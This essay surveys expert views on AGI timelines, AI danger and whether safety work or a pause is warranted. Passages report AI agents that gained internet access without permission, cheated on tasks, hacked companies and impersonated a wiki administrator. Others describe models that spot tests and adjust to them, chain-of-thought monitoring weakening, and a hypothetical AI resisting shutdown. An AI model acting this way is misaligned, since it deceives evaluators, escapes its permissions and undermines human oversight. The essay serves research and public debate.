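# What AI experts think about AI risk: how soon, how dangerous, and whether to act now

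## The remark behind the distinction and the terms it needs

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when machines will match people at most intellectual work, how dangerous such machines would be, and whether research today can make them safer. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others think there is almost nothing to fear. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe that range from effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

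Kelsey Piper, then a staff writer at the news site Vox, suggested a way of sorting the people in between. She was speaking on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in February 2019, in an interview published as *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). She said the experts she came across tended to take one of two attitudes. Some thought, "This is important, we should be working on it." Others thought, "We are really far from AGI", and that nobody knows enough about what AGI will look like for work on it to get anywhere. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across most or all intellectual work. Piper considered this second attitude very different from "Don't worry, nothing's wrong."

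Her three phrases are about different things. The first is about importance and action, and gives no date. The second gives a vague date and a judgement about whether work now would help, but it doesn't mention danger, so a researcher could hold it and still expect AGI to be extremely dangerous when it came. Only the third is a claim about danger. A listener who takes "we are really far from AGI" as reassurance is adding that claim, which the speaker didn't make. The short names for the three attitudes are the work-now view, the too-early view and the dismissive view.

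Piper also said that an accurate account of the field would have to explain why some people think AGI is fairly close and others think it is centuries away, and how anyone could recognise the world as it will look ten or twenty years before AGI. She was giving an impression from her reporting on the subject, which included a long explainer on AI risk in 2018, not survey results. She was not a neutral observer, because she had joined Vox for reasons that came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken AI risk seriously. That may have made her more likely to interpret as a disagreement about timing what someone else would have taken as a dismissal.

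### What the terms mean

Most people who use the term AGI would accept the rough definition above, but the precise definitions differ enough to change the answers. Field told his respondents that AGI meant systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, means AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The strictest definition comes from a panel of experts and forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that outdid every scientist at research but could not do ordinary office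 work would meet Field's definition but not the panel's.

Because of these differences, people who agree about what today's systems do can disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego had made a similar claim in the journal *Nature*, as Johnson reported for the university. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems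 in levels instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and according to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, they place current AI at "emerging" and not yet at "competent". Their chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. A single year hides how unsure the person is. Astral Codex Ten gives a better example, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Some timelines also depend on a condition. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If they do, the median year was 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (half of 80%), but a newspaper would probably leave out the condition and report that experts expect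 AGI by 2050.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This definition follows a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which researchers have put to thousands of AI scientists and which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. "Catastrophic" is a weaker term, and its threshold varies between studies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a global catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examples of catastrophic harm began at one million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars. With about eight billion people alive, the first threshold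 is about 800 million deaths, or 800 times the second, and humanity could recover from either.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. People often quote these figures but seldom say what they cover. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is usually quoted as giving 10% to 25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him describing this as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His figure includes harm that people, organisations and states do with AI, and he did not mention extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his figure alongside those of other well-known people, but cautions that many of them give no date and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader.

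Alexander's P(doom) is 20%, but a broader definition could raise it to 44% without any change in his beliefs. He defines it as the chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses most of its potential in some other way, for instance under a regime with abhorrent values that controls the AI. Counting both outcomes gives 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30), or 44%. Part of the added 24 points is not strictly caused by AI (he includes a nuclear war on the way), so the figure under the survey wording would lie somewhere between 20% and 44%.

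AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, as opposed to making them more capable. Its boundaries are blurred. Piper saw work on the transparency of current systems as closely related to the safety of advanced ones, but the fear that a self-driving car will run somebody over as a separate problem. Where the boundaries are drawn especially affects the too-early view, because it is easier to doubt the value of theorising about machines that do not exist than the value of finding out why an existing one misbehaves.

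### Three questions, and how the answers combine

The dispute involves three questions: how soon AGI will come, how dangerous it will be, and whether work on the danger is useful now. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about AI and the economy similarly combine three questions: how far the technology will advance, how it will then affect growth and jobs, and which policies would be best. To separate them, they asked people to forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about the effects of highly capable AI, and less of it was about the speed of progress. The result concerns growth and employment rather than extinction, but it shows that people can agree on when advanced AI will arrive and still have most of their disagreement left to resolve.

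The same is true of risk. Each row of the grid below pairs a date with a level of danger, and a person in any row can still favor or oppose work on risk now.

| When AGI comes, and how dangerous it is | A reason to favour safety work now | A reason to doubt its value |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and dangerous | Little time remains to find methods that work | Research cannot succeed in the time left, so effort should go into stopping development |
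| Soon and safe | Even a small risk justifies a few researchers | The systems will stay tools that people can switch off |
| Far off and dangerous | Some of the problems may take decades to solve | Nobody knows what AGI will look like, so early work will miss |
| Far off and safe | The same research improves systems already in use | There is no problem to solve, now or later |

Piper's too-early view could go in the right-hand cell of either the third or the fourth row, because her description is consistent with both. The dismissive view belongs in the two "safe" rows.

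The answers can combine in any way, but they can still be related in people's minds. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's risk survey gave a median probability of 10% for an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% even if it is slow. They thought that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

Field's survey contains direct evidence that people mix the answers. He found that 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares total 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

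The writer Cal Newport takes another mixed position in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, is many inventions away if it is possible at all, but that the companies' obsession with it can still do real damage. His case does not fit the grid because he fears harm from the pursuit of superintelligence rather than from superintelligence itself.

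### What sceptics and believers wanted in 2015

Four years before Piper's interview, Alexander compared the two sides and found them closer than the press suggested. Krakovna (2015) summarised his comparison in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* for the Future of Life Institute, which works to steer technology away from large-scale risks. The sceptics in the news articles Alexander read repeatedly said that human-level AI was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that demands to ban AI research were idiotic. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too.

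He described the two sides' recommendations in nearly the same words. Both wanted a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary parts of the problem, with no panic and no bans. He changed only the order, putting the early work first for the sceptics and the warning against panic and bans first for the believers.

The joke is good and makes a fair point, but his method made him more likely to find agreement. He profiled eminent researchers because they had made several strong statements about extreme risk or the near arrival of superhuman AI, so his list could not show how common such opinions were. A sceptic who accepts that a couple of people might look into a problem also concedes little. Piper's second group conceded even less, since they doubted that the work would make progress.

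All this describes opinion in 2015. Calls to slow or stop the development of AI have since become common. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments hold the technology back by treaty. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Alexander now supports activism for a pause, "nervously but committedly", though he would prefer a slowdown to a complete stop and worries that a badly designed pause could make matters worse. A person who says today that "we should be working on it" may want more research, slower development or a treaty. In 2015 hardly anyone on either side of Alexander's comparison was asking for slower development or a treaty.

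### Which experts

Piper did not specify which experts she meant. "Experts" can include people who publish machine-learning papers, staff at the companies that build the largest models, specialists in AI safety, economists who study automation, and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts). There are reasons to listen to each group and reasons to be cautious about its views. Company staff see systems before the public does, but their income depends on those systems. Safety specialists have thought about the danger the longest, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried.

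Opinions about how dangerous AI is depend heavily on which group is asked. Field asked 111 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The exact gap is unreliable because only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. But Alexander describes the same split among people he knows, between most specialists in aligning AI with human aims and ordinary AI experts. Superforecasters and specialists in the subject differ roughly tenfold in their estimates of existential risk, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

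Self-selected audiences can give even more extreme answers. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median answer before the talks was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a very similar question more than two years earlier.

The groups hardly differ on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement about AI's economic effects within groups of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and superforecasters than between them. A person's job is therefore a poor guide to what they expect for growth and employment, though Field's small sample suggests it is a much better guide to whether they fear a catastrophe.

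## The case that AI risk is important and should be worked on now

People who think AI risk should be worked on now mostly rely on an argument that predates today's AI systems. The argument is that a capable system pursues the objective people gave it, but objectives are hard to specify. The more capable the system, the more damage a wrong objective does, and the mistake may be hard to correct by the time anyone notices it. The argument includes no date for AGI, and it doesn't require a machine to be conscious or hostile.

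### From a wrong objective to a catastrophe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gave the best-known short version of the argument in a 2014 comment for the online magazine Edge. He compared the problem to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." AI researchers have since rated the argument in surveys.

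Russell argued that when a system sets many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. For example, a system might divide 100 units of water between farmland and a river, with instructions to maximise the harvest. If every extra unit helps the crops, it will give the farmland all 100. A weaker system that could divert only 10 units would leave 90 in the river, so the same flawed instruction does more damage when the system is more capable. The owners could add the river to the objective, but they would also have to think of everything else the system might harm, such as the groundwater and the towns downstream.

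The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to object that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he calls his earlier objections "layer-1" arguments, meaning first thoughts with well-known answers. One answer is that a chess program reliably finds the winning moves without wanting to win in any human sense. The first step of the argument depends only on that kind of behaviour.

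Russell's picture fits modern language models less neatly, because developers don't write an objective into them line by line. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed" (Pachocki, 2026). Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and then study the result. Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish its assigned goal, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to general principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. Developers can therefore fail by rewarding the wrong thing, as in Russell's version, or by rewarding the right thing and still getting a system that behaves differently outside training.

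The third step, about capability, matters most if AI can go far beyond human ability. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that nothing stops progress at the human level. Their example is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Its president, Nate Soares, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

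Machines have surpassed people many times without any such result. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, lists flight, arithmetic, chess and Go, and notes that societies wrote the rules years after deployment, once they knew how things went wrong. That fairly describes how people made aircraft and cars safer, but it worked because early failures were small enough to survive and the machines did nothing to prevent repairs. The fourth step of the argument is that advanced AI may not meet either condition.

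A machine that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In his Toronto lectures of November 2026, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, suggested that an AI could resist shutdown by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting aims against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

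No one has seen that scenario happen. Christiano's other reason is an observation about existing systems, which can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of how a system will behave outside tests.

### Scaling up failures that people can already see

Piper gave a simpler version in the Wiblin and Harris interview. In 2019, many arguments about AI risk assumed a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Piper thought such a jump quite likely, but she didn't want the case for safety work to depend on it. She started instead from the visible failures of techniques already in use. For example, a game-playing program hacks the game and gives itself a high score, and a program that predicts who should get parole produces racially unequal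 results. She said of these techniques that "scaling them up will mean scaling up the failure modes".

Piper thought her colleague Dylan Matthews, who had been somewhat sceptical of AI risk, had found this version of the argument compelling. He had probably been close to her position before, since he already thought that many problems deserve some resources. The argument also let Piper treat bias in today's algorithms as part of the same problem instead of a distraction from it.

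The argument's weak point is its assumption that failures get worse as systems become more capable. Developers also fix failures, and a more capable model may better understand what people meant. Events in 2026 support both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission, coordinated to cheat on tasks and by July were hacking other companies. In one incident, agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They impersonated its administrator with a username that replaced one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one (Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*). Unlike a program that cheated at a video game, these agents affected other people's computers.

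David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports and who resigned in the autumn, thinks the trend is general. He wrote that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). This is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. They could both be right, because a model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm when it does if people have given it more access and it is better at gaining further access.

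Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides other issues. That objection does not undermine Piper's argument, which depends only on AI systems doing things their makers did not intend as their reach grows.

### From some research to a complete stop

People who accept all this still disagree about how much to do. The mildest position is that some people should work on the problem. Gowers holds this view, though he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular level of risk. Because he doesn't know how worried to be and the stakes are very high, he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation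 (0.001 × about 8 billion people). Beyond the basic argument, this assumes only that the work has some chance of helping. The 0.1 figure is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that mathematicians can achieve it. Tsimerman expects that a treaty to slow AI down would do far more.

The signatories of the 2023 statement went further and called for making AI risk a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most cited living scientists in AI. A global priority is harder to justify than having a few researchers work on the problem, because governments have limited attention and money for rare disasters. The risk has to be large compared with pandemics and nuclear war, and governments have to be able to reduce it in ways that researchers can't alone. Hinton has said he would tell governments that there is a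 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. The statement did not specify any policy, so people who wanted very different policies could sign it.

Christiano wants AI development to slow. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise China could steal the technology halfway through, and a company that then saw its models going wrong could no longer slow down.

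A slowdown makes sense only if safety methods are falling behind, people would use the extra time to catch up, less careful developers would not take the lead, and development could start again afterwards. The blogger wolajacy doubts the last condition in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), arguing that AI progress depends on huge investment and that a pause would probably frighten investors away for a long time. Wolajacy also thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. People who accept that comparison can agree with Christiano about the danger and still oppose a pause.

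MIRI (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and it supports an international agreement to prohibit the attempt. The case for a ban also assumes that nothing milder would be enough. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) writes that other measures may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level." A ban would have to work almost everywhere, because by MIRI's reasoning one violator could cause the catastrophe. MIRI's prediction is limited to present methods, so a real advance in safety would remove this reason for the ban.

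### Two insiders in the autumn of 2026

In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He gives no probability of extinction. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

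Based partly on private "internal results" at OpenAI, he expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development. Outsiders can't check those results, and a company's chief scientist may overrate what the company is about to achieve. The rest of his case is easier to examine. He argues that training can work well on average and still fail in situations it didn't cover. His example is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to the limit against manipulating people, but they took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other situations.

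His most specific worry is about monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish those steps, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in them, and researchers can then read them for warning signs. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's evaluations show this method becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

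- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Newer models can do much more without writing any reasoning at all.

He considers these problems difficult but not necessarily insurmountable. The loss still matters because he also thinks nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, or apply what they learned to new situations. Without one, developers have to observe what models do, and one of their best methods for doing that is getting worse.

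Pachocki also says the strongest argument he knows for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. He still concludes that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His position is in tension with OpenAI's decision to direct its research towards recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier. That may be why he asks for rules that bind everyone.

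Geoffrey Irving is more pessimistic. He worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to align superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (October 2026), he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He expects what people do in the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, and thinks a pause should start now.

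Irving says he is "not claiming precision" with his 50% estimate, which reflects how many basic questions about AI remain open. He argues that the means are within reach, because an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. Irving considers these very close to what companies deliberately train for. But a 50% estimate also depends on what an AI would try to do, not only on what it could do.

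Irving explained his doubts about that in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He said that all the evidence about today's safety methods comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people who supervise them, and nobody has data from beyond that point. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022, which his team had trained fairly successfully to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems.

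Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he objects to relying on that. He says he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were already disagreeing about this in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Much of the dispute about risk depends on which of them is right.

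Irving told TIME in 2024 that alignment was solvable but that progress was slow, and he told Reed that the companies' plans could work. He worries, though, that while developers can notice a weak model and try again, they may not be able to undo a serious alignment failure. He also thinks a pause would sacrifice less than people fear, since businesses could spend years learning to use the models they already have.

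### Possible, likely, and the lack of measurements

The strongest objection to the case is that it moves from "this could happen" to "this will probably happen" without any measurements. Nobody knows how often training produces a dangerous objective, how often developers would miss it, or how often they would be unable to correct it in time. Suppose a catastrophe requires all three, and that each has a 90% chance once the ones before it have happened. The risk is then about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 50% each it is 12.5%, and at 10% each it is 0.1%. The argument is the same in all three cases, so by itself it gives no reason to believe one figure over the others.

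Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20%, and also at more than 50%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports. Researchers writing in Scientific American were sceptical that numerical forecasts of extinction help with policy. The available evidence about present systems is fairly reassuring on loss of control. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they are not capable of causing it.

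Irving replies that the measurement critics want may not exist until it is too late to use. No one can count how often superintelligent systems escape control before building any, and people regularly insure against disasters whose probability they know only roughly. The lack of data doesn't support a low estimate any more than a high one. Researchers can also measure some parts of the risk, such as how often a model recognises that it is being tested or how much its written reasoning reveals. Pachocki reports that this reasoning is revealing less.

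This reply is enough to justify research. Even a 0.1% risk means about eight million expected deaths, and a few hundred researchers cost very little by comparison. It is a much weaker defence of a permanent ban, because MIRI's argument requires catastrophe to be the most likely outcome, and uncertainty can't establish that. Not knowing whether AI will kill everyone doesn't justify Irving's 50% estimate either. But his call for a pause doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even at 10%, it would be reasonable to wait a few years for better evidence, provided that development could resume afterwards.

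## The case that AGI is far off and safety work is premature

The view that safety work is premature combines two claims that need separate evidence: that AGI is a long way off, and that nobody yet understands it well enough to make it safer. AGI could be fifty years away and still raise mathematical problems that researchers can start on today. It could also be five years away but depend on an invention nobody has made yet, in which case research on current systems might not apply to it.

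### Mars, frisbees and jet engines

Andrew Ng offered the best-known analogy for this view in March 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that an evil AI might exist in hundreds or thousands of years, but he couldn't see how to work on the problem productively now. Overpopulation on Mars would be a serious problem, but it is far off because nobody lives there, and planning for it now would be premature because a planner would know almost nothing about the settlement. That was seven years before ChatGPT, and Ng has since moved to a different argument. In 2023 he said he did not see how AI could cause human extinction, which is a claim about danger rather than timing.

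In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people overestimate the speed of AI progress, partly because they judge machines as they would judge each other. Someone who can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee can also say what shape a frisbee is, but an image-labelling program of that time could not. Current models can answer such questions, though the mistake he described is still easy to make. Brooks also thought people extend exponential trends too far and forget how long new technology takes to deploy. He quoted the old rule that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, and he argued that any challenges from very intelligent machines would arrive gradually enough for people to adjust. Every January since 2018, he has graded his own predictions, which had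 dates attached.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best case in May 2024 for the claim that researchers don't yet know enough about AGI to make it safe. He imagined someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented, he argued, and AI researchers did not yet have a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. His argument doesn't depend on AGI being centuries away. The first jet airliner entered service in 1952, only 27 years after his imaginary warning, and engineers learned about some of its worst faults by investigating crashes. In October 2024, LeCun said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

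### The abilities that may still be missing

The technical argument that AGI is far off is that AI systems lack some human abilities and nobody knows how to supply them. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against assuming that success at narrow tasks is a first step towards general intelligence, repeating an earlier critic's comparison to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards landing on the moon. If something essential is missing, making current systems larger won't be enough to reach AGI. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that it would be.

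LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on such models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that language models imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions.

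Another reason AGI may be far off is that machines often need far more examples than people do. That matters little when a computer can generate the examples itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare chess with self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and learning from the data, but this took more than two decades because the harm from crashes meant developers could expand each round only a little. Language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only for a limited set of tasks, and that there may never be a single algorithm that extends it to every task.

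People also keep learning after their training ends. A person stuck on a problem can sleep on it and return with a better way of thinking about it. Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, that current AI systems can't do this, and that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop them from forgetting facts and skills. He called these ideas hypotheses that still need testing.

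Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, put more weight on agency, the ability to carry out a plan and change it when something goes wrong. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed how Anthropic's model Claude played *Pokémon Red*. Claude had learned what to do from many walkthroughs, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Erdil also had an evolutionary reason for expecting such skills to come late. Computers needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power to play chess like a world champion than like a club player. Such a wide gap between people suggests that evolution never optimised them for chess. Nearly everyone can assemble furniture, though, so evolution probably did optimise people for handling objects, and that ability should be harder for machines to match.

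This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. Narayanan and Kapoor call the paradox "neither true nor useful" in *At a glance*, a list of their essays. People who expect slow change can therefore disagree about what is slowing it down.

Results from 2026 have weakened some of these reasons much more than others. In July, Narayanan named creativity as a barrier to humanlike AI and said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. Narayanan does expect AI to do best at tasks with verifiable answers, and a computer can check a proof. But being able to check a proof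 doesn't show anyone how to find it, and mathematicians had failed to find this one even though they could check proofs too.

AI agents have also improved. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Those papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, far beyond what Claude could manage in *Pokémon* a year earlier, but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the agents predate the models released that autumn. Still, the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August, that tests with easily checked answers leave out much of what researchers do.

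The mathematical results are weaker evidence about world models, continual learning and physical work, because a system can find a proof without handling physical objects or permanently learning from the attempt. The case that AGI is far off now depends more on gaps in these abilities and less on gaps in reasoning, which many people would have listed first a few years ago.

### How short "long" timelines have become

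People who expect AGI late have brought their dates forward. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes how the vocabulary changed in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). In the essay's opening, which *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* reproduces, she recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within their lifetimes, perhaps in 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would arrive in, say, the next 30. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words to defend a probability of just over 10% that it would arrive by 2036.

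By 2025, industry leaders and traditional sceptics were forecasting human-level AI in about three to twenty years. A twenty-year forecast, once bold, is now conservative. Toner concludes that people can no longer dismiss human-level AI as science fiction, and that technical and policy work should start immediately even if the slower forecasts are right.

A reader of the forum post objected that timelines had shortened mainly in the tech circles Toner knows. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes." The reader suggested that the physicists might not know the latest AI, or that the AI specialists might not know how hard physics is. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2050, is also outside Toner's range, though they used an unusually strict definition of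 AGI.

Erdil's own forecasts have changed in the same way. Before he looked into AI, he might have put economic growth of 30% a year about 200 years away. In November 2023 he expected AI that could do any remote job in about 40 years, and in the 2025 podcast he said 30. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, and uses him as an example of someone with long timelines. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). These forecasts cover different milestones, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But if "full automation" includes physical jobs, he now expects it sooner than he used to expect the automation of remote work alone.

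Matthew Barnett, Erdil's colleague at Epoch AI, asked him why he didn't "update all the way" if new evidence always shortened his timeline, since someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. He accepted that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about the AI companies' revenue, which he considered more important. He had expected the leading companies to need ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by 2025 he thought they would do it by 2028 or 2029.

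Erdil doesn't use his later median as a reason to wait. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will accelerate its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029. His opponent in Patel's debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50%. Patel reports that they agreed society needs a workable plan in either case. Erdil also expects AI-controlled robots to be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which would weaken the argument from physical work.

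### Slow effects from fast-moving technology

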